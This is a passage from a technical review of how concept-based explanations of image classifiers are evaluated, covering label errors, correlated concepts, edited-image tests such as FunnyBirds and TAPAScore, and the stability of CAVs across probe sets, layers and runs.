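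The metric is good at telling systematic errors from random ones but doesn't seem reliable for choosing a labeller. The average correlation on Elements was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable because its correlation is the lowest. Under the correct rule, the order is reversed, with values of 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78 respectively. The three correlations are close together, so their ranking may mean little. A bad labeller can also score well. One that never detects stripes makes a systematic error, since it is wrong in every striped image, but if the network spreads its evidence for stripes over many numbers, the errors will correlate only weakly with each one.

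Calculating the errors also requires true labels, which are usually missing when people use a vision-language model. A small labeled sample may be enough. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (*Concepts Worth Having*, 2026) combined such a model with expert labels for as little as 1% of the data and got more accurate concepts than from the model alone.

### Concepts that always occur together

Even perfect labels cannot separate two concepts that always appear together. Section after section of a bird's plumage has the same colour, and in CUB "blue forehead" and "blue crown" are among the most strongly correlated attributes. (Such correlations also distort importance scores, as the tests of ICON showed.)

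Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained concept predictors on synthetic images in which two of six 3D shapes always occurred together, then tested them on images in which all the shapes occurred independently. When the torus and the icosphere (a faceted ball) were paired, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus but 43.1% for the icosphere, because the predictor had learned to detect the torus and used it to predict both shapes. When the cube and the sphere were paired, the predictor learned neither properly, and accuracy was 66.1% for the cube and 78.4% for the sphere.

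Accuracy for the icosphere dropped only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, although a weaker correlation was enough with less training data. An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training set, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Heidemann and colleagues instead compare accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain only one. On CUB, the difference in accuracy was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs.

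These predictors were trained together with their networks, but the same problem affects CAVs. If every probe image with a blue crown also has a blue forehead, a direction that detects either one fits the labels.

### Is a wrong location the method's fault or the network's?

A heatmap for "grey leg" that covers the whole bird may itself be misleading. Each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so a bright spot over the wing may reflect evidence from the leg. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that heatmaps for "wing" covered the entire bird, and suggested that existing heatmap methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

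Masking tests concepts without using heatmaps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered either the body part that a concept refers to or an unrelated part, then measured how much the concept score changed. On CUB, the average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for an unrelated one. For a label-free bottleneck, which also builds on an existing network, it was 0.053 and 0.052. The heatmaps are therefore not the only problem, since the scores changed almost as much when an unrelated part was covered. Covering a bird's tail didn't stop the model from predicting the tail's colour, because it could infer the colour from the body or head.

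Correlations in the data partly explain why networks predict a concept from the wrong part of an image. Raman and colleagues ran the same test on synthetic images in which the shape at each position was independent of the others. Covering the shape that a concept named changed the concept's score by 0.500, while covering another shape changed it by 0.052. So a network can predict a concept from the right part of an image when nothing else in the image predicts it.

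Saralajew and colleagues trained the same network design on two kinds of labels, so the differences in their results come from the labels. The network computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which shows exactly where the evidence is. When every image of a species had the same labels, the network located head concepts near the right place 80% of the time but body concepts only 18% of the time. It mostly used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail, since the head is a good guide to the species. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

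Limiting the network's field of view to small patches also reduces the species information in its concept scores. In the same study, a linear classifier recovered the species from these scores 72% of the time with a standard ResNet50, 43% with 33-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Concept accuracy fell too, from 95.8% to 90.4% and then 76.2%, because small patches cut off shapes and patterns.

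Those networks learned their concepts during training, whereas a post-hoc method has to use the activations of a network that is already trained. Researchers could test whether the probe images or the network's activations are at fault in a particular case by keeping the network fixed and learning "grey leg" again from photographs in which leg colour varies independently of species. If the new direction responds to legs, the old probe images were at fault. If no direction does, that layer probably doesn't represent leg colour separately, and the network may never have needed it to recognise the bird. The original explanation is wrong in both cases, because the score labelled "grey leg" measured something else.

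## Does editing one feature of an image change the right concept?

Two photographs of the same bird that differ only in leg colour directly test a concept named "grey leg". The concept's score should be higher for the photograph with grey legs, and the scores for other concepts should stay the same. If the explanation also includes grey legs as an important feature for a species, the logit for that species should change too.

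In the toy classifier, editing the stripes out of the zebra photograph changes the activation from $(3, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$. This affects the original concepts and the rotated pair differently:

| Concept | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0 |
| Body shape | 2 | 2 |
| "Striped animal" (rotated) | 3.54 | 1.41 |
| "More stripes than body" (rotated) | 0.71 | −1.41 |

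Comparing outputs couldn't rule out the rotated pair. But editing one feature lowers both rotated concepts' scores by 2.12, so neither concept isolates a single feature.

### What an edit adds to correlation

Suppose 90% of the toy zebras and 10% of the horses stand on grass, and the classifier ignores grass. Adding grass to a photograph or removing it then doesn't change the probability of "zebra". But the average probability is 0.90 for photographs with grass and 0.21 for those without, so grass looks important.

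Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this distinction into a measure. The causal effect of a concept $C$ on the classifier's output $f$ is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{do}(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{do}(C = 0)],$$

where "do" means setting the concept in the image and leaving everything else alone. For grass, the effect on the probability of "zebra" is 0, whereas simply comparing photographs with and without grass gives 0.69. For stripes, the effect is $0.98 - 0.12 = 0.86$.

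Goyal and colleagues first used drawings of a single bar, where the class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour. They varied how often each colour appeared with each orientation, trained a network on each version of the dataset, and recoloured the test bars to measure the exact effect of colour on the network's output.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference without editing | TCAV score |
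|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In another run, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network ignored colour, but TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused the high score. It could also be because TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size.

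### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) extended exact edits to a more realistic classification task. Its dataset contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The renderer can redraw a scene without one of these parts.

Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training set, so the edited images resemble ones the network was trained on. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, so its training label gave equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

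Their benchmark scores three properties:

- **Completeness.** Keeping only the parts that the explanation lists should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. The explanation should also leave out parts whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.
- **Correctness.** The explanation should rank the parts by how much the logit changes when each one is removed.
- **Contrastivity.** Explanations for two other species should each highlight the parts that the bird shares with that species.

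The correctness score is

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$ between the stated importances and the measured changes. If removing the beak, wings and tail lowers the logit by 5, 3 and 1, but the explanation ranks the wings first and the beak second, the correlation is 0.5 and the score is 0.75.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, nearly all of which produced heatmaps. They did not test TCAV, ACE or CRAFT. The closest to a concept method was ProtoPNet, a network with built-in explanations of the form "this patch looks like that training patch". Of 1,000 patches it picked out, only 510 shared any bird part with the training patch they supposedly resembled, and 26.3% of the extracted patches touched no bird part. They separately tested counterfactual visual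 explanations, which swap regions between two images until the class changes. Even when the birds differed in one part and faced the same way, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair joined regions with no part in common, such as an eye and a neck.

*ConEx* has since tested a post-hoc concept method on the benchmark and reports 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity, ahead of all five heatmap methods it was compared with. If the correctness score uses the original formula, 0.64 means an average rank correlation of only 0.28. The researchers also gave the method the five parts as its concepts, so the scores are little evidence of whether it can find or name concepts itself.

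Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter, because it treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to identify a species, removing just one of them barely changes the prediction, so both look unimportant.

### Checking a concept's direction

Pairs of images can also show where a CAV should point. Subtracting the activation of the image without the concept from that of the image with it gives the direction in which the concept changes the network's activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used this direction in *Navigating Neural Space* to compare two ways of computing a CAV. The usual way, as in TCAV, is to train a linear classifier and take its weights. The alternative is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

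The linear classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the difference of averages because they also compensate for unrelated variation. Suppose close-up photographs raise the toy classifier's stripes number and lower its body-shape number by the same amount. Stripes still add $(3, 0)$ on average, so the difference of averages points along $(1, 0)$. But a linear classifier can separate the two groups better by adding some of the second number, which cancels part of the close-up effect. If the close-up effect and the independent noise in each number all have a variance of 1, the best weights point along $(2, 1)$. The derivative of the "horse" logit in that direction is 2, so TCAV would give stripes a score of 1 for "horse", although stripes contribute nothing to that logit.

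Pahde and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They edited skin photographs by adding a timestamp, hand X-rays by raising the brightness, and FunnyBirds images by changing one part. At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, but the classifier separated images with and without the concept better.

They also made a version of FunnyBirds in which a single part defines each class and the other parts are random, so an accurate network has to use that part. For two of three networks, TCAV gave the defining parts the strongest possible scores when it computed CAVs as a difference of averages, but weaker scores when it took them from classifiers. For wings, noise in one classifier's CAV made the overall sensitivity negative.

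Pahde and colleagues still recommend the classifier's weights for detecting whether a concept is present, including in post-hoc bottleneck models, where the final classifier can compensate for a skewed direction.

### Edits made by a generator

Researchers can't re-render a real photograph without its stripes, so most studies of photographs use a generative model to edit them. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can generate images from a code plus a concept label. Changing the label while keeping the code fixed should change only that concept in the image.

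One method generates both images of a pair, and another encodes a real image and generates only its counterpart. Generating both gave good estimates. For the most biased bars, the estimate was 0.59 and the true effect 0.58. For an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers, the estimate was 0.65 and the true effect 0.69. Starting from a real image gave estimates of only 0.30 and 0.35, about half the true effects.

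Two checks can reveal a bad generator. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and on coloured digits it did (0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2). Changing a meaningless random label should have almost no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. Goyal and colleagues warn that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right, because the generator may still change correlated concepts together.

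Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, applied generated edits to faces from CelebA. Their measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$ would change the prediction from $\hat{y}$ to $\hat{y}'$:

$$P\big(\hat{y}_{\text{do}(C = c')} = \hat{y}' \mid C = c,\ \hat{y}\big).$$

One of Bjøru and colleagues' classifiers labels faces as young or old. Among faces it labelled young, giving the person grey hair changed the label to "old" in 31.8% of cases, while adding glasses did so in 0.2%. Grey hair changed the label for 58.0% of the men but only 18.1% of the women. However, the generated images with grey hair were poorer in quality, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected some classifications.

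Bjøru and colleagues also compared the edits with TCAV on a classifier of "attractive" faces. According to TCAV, removing arched eyebrows would push the prediction towards "attractive" for only about 1% of the men labelled unattractive. When the generator removed the eyebrows from young men with that label, 21.4% were then classified as "attractive". Bjøru and colleagues suspect that correlated concepts influenced TCAV, but the generator may also have altered more than the eyebrows, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two is wrong.

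Their framework can also let a change in one concept affect others, using a causal graph in which, for example, makeup affects whether a nose looks pointy. Adding makeup to women labelled unattractive changed the label in 41.0% of cases with these knock-on effects and 35.3% without them. The larger figure is more relevant to what would happen if a woman wore makeup, but the smaller one is a better test of the concept "makeup", because pointy noses should be a separate concept. The larger figure also depends on the graph, and a language model chose the direction of many of its arrows.

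An edit can also test an importance score. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes editing a concept out of a class's images and measuring how much the concept's importance score falls. It compares concepts learned from real photographs with concepts learned from generated ones, to see whether generated photographs are a good substitute. The test wouldn't work for TCAV at a linear last layer, where no edit can change the score.

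### Edited photographs for testing autoencoders

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues published two sets of edited photographs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). For synCUB, the image generator Flux2 changed one attribute of the bird in a CUB photograph, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one. The researchers gave it a second photograph showing the desired attribute and instructed it to preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, Flux2 removed every instance of one kind of object from a COCO scene, such as all the umbrellas. Klotz and colleagues didn't add objects, because many additions would look unrealistic.

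| Dataset | Pairs generated | Pairs kept | Concepts edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| synCUB | 3,063 | 2,933 | 43 attributes |
| synCOCO | 9,000 | 2,534 | 79 kinds of object |

A classifier flagged doubtful edits for people to inspect. On synCOCO, people also inspected the pairs the classifier had passed and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object remained. On synCUB, they inspected only the flagged pairs. In a blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, 10.7% failed, so roughly a tenth of the pairs in synCUB may have faulty edits.

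Klotz and colleagues used these pairs to test sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. The autoencoders had between 128 and 4,096 latents. The researchers had to work out which latents stood for which attribute before they could measure how a latent responds to an edit.

### Matching several latents to one attribute

The matching uses the original photographs and their annotations. A latent counts as "on" in an image if its activation is above zero. Its precision $P$ for an attribute is the share of images where it is on that have the attribute, and its recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute where it is on. The F-score combines the two:

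$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

$F_1$ weights precision and recall equally, while $F_{0.5}$ favours precision.

An autoencoder may split one attribute over several latents, so the method builds a small group for each attribute:

1. Choose the latent with the highest $F_{0.5}$ for the attribute.
2. Set aside the images with the attribute that this latent already covers.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones, and count the group as "on" whenever any of its latents is on.
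4. Stop after three latents, or earlier if a new one doesn't improve the group's $F_1$.

Suppose photographs 1 to 4 out of ten show a bird with a striped belly, and the autoencoder has these latents:

| Latent | On in photographs | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes on the belly | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Bold stripes on the belly | 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
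| Stripes anywhere | 1 to 7 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Matching by $F_1$ would choose the "stripes anywhere" latent and stop at a score of 0.73, because that latent already covers all four striped bellies. With $F_{0.5}$, the method chooses the latent for fine stripes, then the one for bold stripes, and the pair matches the attribute perfectly.

Klotz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a different split, in which one latent responds to stripes and the other to the belly region. Their method can't represent a striped belly by grouping these latents. A striped belly requires both to be on, but the group counts as on when either one is, so it would also include striped wings and plain bellies. The method works for attributes that the autoencoder has divided into subtypes, but not for attributes that combine separate properties.

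A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

### TAPAScore

Once each attribute has its group of latents, the edited pairs show whether the group responds. Let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is on in the original image and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{z}_i$ be the same for the edited image. For a group $G$ of latents, the response is

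$$\delta_G = \max_{i \in G} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in G} z_i.$$

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) averages the responses over all pairs and subtracts the response for the removed attribute from that for the added one:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

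If an edit turns a plain belly into a striped one, the "striped belly" group should switch on and the "plain belly" group should switch off, for a score of $1 - (-1) = 2$. If the "striped belly" group was already on because the bird has striped wings, its response is 0 and the score is at most 1. Edits in synCOCO only remove objects, so the maximum score there is 1, and scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

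The tennis pictures in COCO show why the edits are needed. The latent that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. A latent for tennis in general can match the label "sports ball" fairly well, but it should stay active when an edit removes only the ball.

### Trained, untrained and random latents

Klotz and colleagues first checked whether each measure could tell trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations.

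| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAScore | response to edits | near zero for untrained and random latents |
| Matching score | agreement with annotations | clearly lower for untrained and random latents |
| Monosemanticity (MS) | similarity of the images that activate a latent | barely changed on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | how well latents predict attributes | barely changed on CUB, but dropped on COCO |
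| CKNNA | whether similar images stay similar | higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones |

The MS result seriously weakens the average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts. Klotz and colleagues note that MS was designed for single latents, not whole autoencoders, so it may still be useful for comparing latents. The CKNNA result is less surprising, since random projections can preserve the distances between images.

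Random weights are an easy opponent, though. Telling good autoencoders from mediocre ones is harder, and there the two new measures often disagree.

### Better matches, weaker responses

The matching score and TAPAScore diverged most clearly for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the 32 strongest latents for each image. On CUB with CLIP, their matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, had a fairly steady TAPAScore at all sizes.

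On COCO, matching improved as the number of latents grew, then levelled off at around 512 to 1,024. TAPAScore declined beyond that point for two of the four designs and at 4,096 for JumpReLU, while Matryoshka peaked at 2,048. The declines were milder with DINOv2, and among Matryoshka autoencoders on synCUB, the largest had the highest TAPAScores. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size depends on the design and the network.

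Across all the autoencoders, matching and TAPAScore were positively correlated on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. A good match with COCO's labels was therefore almost no help in predicting how an autoencoder would respond when an object was removed from an image.

One possible reason is that larger dictionaries contain more latents for an object's typical surroundings, such as tennis courts for balls. These latents match the object's labels without depending on the object itself. Subtracting an untrained autoencoder's score removes matches that occur by chance, but it doesn't remove these, because balls and tennis courts really are correlated.

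### Did anything else change?

TAPAScore doesn't penalise changes in attributes the edit was meant to leave alone. Klotz and colleagues measured those changes separately and found that the groups for untouched attributes switched on or off 21% of the time on average on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They call these rates low and conclude that such changes can't explain the high TAPAScores, but an edit isn't very selective if it also switches the groups for about a fifth of the other attributes, as on synCUB.

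Some of the switching may happen because Flux2 redraws the whole photograph, which may change details other than the edited attribute. To measure how much the redrawing contributes, one could have Flux2 redraw photographs without changing any attribute and count the switches.

On synCOCO, redrawing could also inflate TAPAScore. An object's groups are usually on before it is removed, so any disturbance is more likely to switch them off than on, and the score rises each time a group switches off. The average over untouched objects is a poor control for this because most of them were never in the picture. A better control would use only objects that remain in the picture after the edit.

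The annotations also limit the evaluation. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds that activated the latents most strongly had orange underparts instead, so the latents had probably learned the colour but not its location. One photograph was labelled as lacking a striped breast but clearly showed one. Purple underparts are so rare in CUB that none of the top four images for that attribute showed them. Many latents match no annotation, and neither measure shows whether these represent useful but unlabelled concepts or nothing recognisable.

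These tests also don't include a classifier. CLIP and DINOv2 turn an image into an activation, and a latent can respond perfectly to striped bellies even if a classifier built on that activation gives them no weight. Researchers could test for this by adding a classifier and recording its logits on the same edited pairs. In the toy example, removing the stripes should lower the zebra logit by 6 points. If it fell by only 1, the explanation would have overstated the importance of stripes, even though it had detected them correctly.

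## Do the explanations stay the same when they should?

Editing out a zebra's stripes should change the explanation of the photograph. Many other changes should not, because they affect neither the classifier nor anything it uses in the image. They can enter at several points, and each needs its own metric:

| What changes | Metric | Perfect stability |
|---|---|---|
| Random images used to fit a CAV | variance of the CAV's entries over repeated runs, added up | 0 |
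| Probe dataset or concept images | cosine similarity of the two CAVs for one concept | 1 |
| Layer | agreement between layers on whether a concept helps or hurts the class | 1 |
| Training run of the concept finder | average cosine similarity after pairing up the concepts of two runs | 1 |
| Small details of the image | overlap between the two explanations, or the relative change in the concept vector (as in PACE) | 1 or 0 |

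### A different draw of random images

TCAV fits a CAV by separating concept images from random ones. Labelled concept images are scarce, so each run usually reuses the same few dozen with different random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) found that the resulting variance in the CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images.

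The reason is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of averages. The average of the concept images is the same in every run, so all the variation comes from the average of the random images. The average of $N$ independently drawn random images has $1/N$ of the variance of a single one.

Suppose that in the toy classifier, striped pictures average $(3, 1)$ and random photographs average $(1, 1)$, so the CAV should be $(2, 0)$. Across random photographs, each coordinate has a variance of 4.

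| Random images | Total variance of the CAV | Typical error in each number | Tilt from such an error in body shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 18° |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 6° |

Ten times as many images cut the variance by a factor of ten, but the typical error only by a factor of about three.

For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed and let $N$ grow without limit. If $v_N$ is the CAV from $N$ random images and $v_\infty$ is its limit, they prove that

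$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

so for large $N$ the errors follow a bell curve with covariance of about $\Sigma/N$. The theorem assumes that the CAV has a limit and shows how fast it gets there. It also requires the random activations to surround the average concept activation on all sides and not to include extreme values too often. In experiments with 10 to 300 random images, the variance followed the $1/N$ pattern on a ResNet-50 and three other image networks, as well as on text and tabular data.

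The variance of TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off, even though the CAVs kept getting steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to "borderline" images, whose logit barely changes along the CAV, so that a tiny change in the CAV's direction can reverse the sign of the derivative.

In the toy classifier, the horse logit has the gradient $(0, 2)$. If a run finds the CAV $(2, e)$ with a small error $e$, the derivative is $2e$, and the TCAV score for "horse" is 1 when $e$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Both are about equally likely, so the score's variance is 0.25 whether the run uses a hundred random images or a million. Averaging the scores of 20 runs with 100 random images each reduces the variance to $0.25/20 = 0.0125$, whereas a single run with all 2,000 images leaves it at 0.25. The average settles near 0.5, which correctly indicates no consistent influence.

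An exact zero like this should be rare in a real network, and the results for images close to zero would settle with enough random images. Some of the levelling off may therefore only mean that 300 random images were too few.

To get a stable direction, for instance for removing a bias from the activations, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of averages with as many random images as the budget allows. To get stable TCAV scores, they recommend splitting the random images over many runs of modest size and averaging the scores. The number of images needed for a given precision differs between layers and networks, so it has to be worked out separately for each.

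Using more random images brings the concept activation vector (CAV) closer to its limit, but it doesn't correct a bad set of concept images, because the limit itself depends on those images.

### A different probe dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two probe datasets to explain the same classifier, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, are image collections with labels for objects and their parts.

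Their simplest explanation was a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels. These were some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp | bed, frame, wood, sofa |

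NetDissect, a method that names single neurons, was just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on which of the two datasets it used. For example, it named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For TCAV, the researchers compared the two CAVs for each of 32 concepts. The two CAVs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative. Yet the CAVs detected their concepts well within their own datasets. A random image with the concept scored higher than a random image without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

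Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that explanations change with the probe dataset because the datasets differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend using probe images that resemble the classifier's training data. Doing so also reduces the probe-to-task shift in bottleneck models.

The cosine similarities probably overstate the problem, because very different directions can separate the same images, as the Elements experiment with random label errors showed. Comparing two CAVs fitted to separate halves of ADE20k would give a baseline for judging the 0.08, and testing each CAV on the other dataset would show whether it still detects the concept. The changes in the explanations are stronger evidence of a problem, since a reader would draw different conclusions from "ice rink" and "plaything". But some of these changes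 may occur because an explanation can only use concepts labeled in its probe dataset.

### Generated concept images

Concept images could come from an image generator instead of a search. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* tested this in May 2026 with 41 concepts, three generators and four ImageNet classifiers. Each generator made 200 images per concept from a fixed prompt.

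The CAVs from generated images only partly matched those from real ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.59. The averages hide large differences between concepts, which the supplement to the study lists:

| Concept and class | Cosine similarity to the real CAV | Importance with real images | Importance with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed, for "honeycomb" | 0.71–0.87 | 0.193 | 0.110–0.193 |
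| Striped, for "zebra" | 0.34–0.62 | 0.195 | 0.033–0.111 |
| Fin, for "tench" (a fish) | 0.15–0.32 | 0.055 | 0.002–0.006 |

Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV, measures importance here as the size of a concept's contribution. A user who relied on generated images of fins would conclude that fins hardly matter for recognising a tench.

The generated images nevertheless looked better on stability. The researchers split each concept's images into two sets, computed a CAV from each and compared the two. At every set size, the CAVs from generated images agreed more closely than those from real photographs, probably because the generated images are too alike. The average CLIP similarity between images of the same concept was 0.74 for real images and 0.86 to 0.91 for generated ones. If a generator draws nearly the same fin every time, the CAVs will agree closely on the direction for that particular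 fin, which may not be the direction for fins in general.

When the researchers edited the concept out of the class images, its importance fell by 0.031 on average with real concept images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. The CAVs from generated images were steadier, but they also responded less to an edit that should lower the concept's importance.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

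An explanation of "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this order is plausible by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from a ResNet18's activations and comparing their performance with that of scene and bird classifiers. They used normalised average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank at the top and adjusts for how common the concept is.

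| Dataset | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, CUB species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) explains a prediction by writing it as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. In each of the ten scenes examined, at least one of the five concepts IBD ranked most important was harder to learn than the scene itself, and for "bathroom" and "kitchen" all five were.

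Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, and they call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Requiring a concept to be easier to learn than the class seems too strict, because a class can be easier to learn than every concept it depends on. Several weak cues can add up to a reliable prediction. For example, if five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A network may also use a concept at an early layer and keep little trace of it in later layers.

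The absolute numbers are more worrying than the comparison. If a linear classifier can barely detect a CUB attribute in the activations, they only weakly determine a direction for it, and the direction may depend mostly on which photographs were in the probe set.

### A different layer

A concept's effect on a class can also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a CAV at one layer can have the same effect as a CAV at a later one. If $f$ is the computation between the two layers, $a$ is the activation at the first, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two CAVs, the consistency error is

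$$\lVert f(a + v_1) - (f(a) + v_2) \rVert.$$

They prove that the error can be zero for every image only if $f$ is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly along $v_1$. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose the toy network's earlier layer has a number for stripes, which the next layer caps at 3. Adding one unit of stripes raises the later number for a faintly striped animal at 1 but not for a zebra already at 3, so no single step at the later layer can match the effect on both images.

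On a ResNet-50, the error for "striped" was smaller than for random directions but never zero, even when the researchers optimised $v_2$ to reduce it.

To see how often this changes the conclusion, they count the layers where the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. If that share is $q$, the layer consistency score is

$$|2(q - 0.5)|.$$

The score is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they split evenly. If coin tosses decided the results for four layers, the average score would be 0.375. The actual average was 0.84 on the synthetic Elements images and 0.87 on ImageNet, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower.

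In one case on Elements, "cross" appeared to support the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next. The CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer, so poor detection doesn't explain the contradiction. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, both scores can be correct, but it is a mistake to report either one as the whole network's sensitivity to crosses. They recommend testing several layers.

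### The company a concept keeps

Nicolson and colleagues also trained networks on different versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

In an intermediate version of the dataset, only triangles could be red, but triangles could have other colours too. TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The researchers think the network is unlikely to have used colour, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. But a network could use red as additional evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes, since only triangles are red. Recolouring the triangles and recording the logit would show whether the network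 uses colour.

A CAV can encode position in the same way. At a layer that keeps a grid of positions, the CAV contains a vector for each position, and the length of that vector shows how much the position counts. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms. When the probe images had stripes only on the left, the norms were large on the left and close to zero elsewhere. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left got a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right was often no different from random.

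Their case study on skin cancer shows how much the negative examples matter. The classifier detected melanoma, and the concepts were features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The CAVs were only 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60–75% accurate with images in which doctors had marked the feature as absent. But the second method made the CAV for regular vessels more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, probably because both used the same negatives. If both CAVs mostly represent the presence of visible vessels, they can't distinguish regular vessels from irregular ones.

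Many of the TCAV scores for these features were consistent across layers with either set of negative examples, and they also matched medical expectations. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores.

### A second training run

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can end with different dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measure the agreement by pairing each concept in one dictionary with a concept in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity:

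$$\text{stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|,$$

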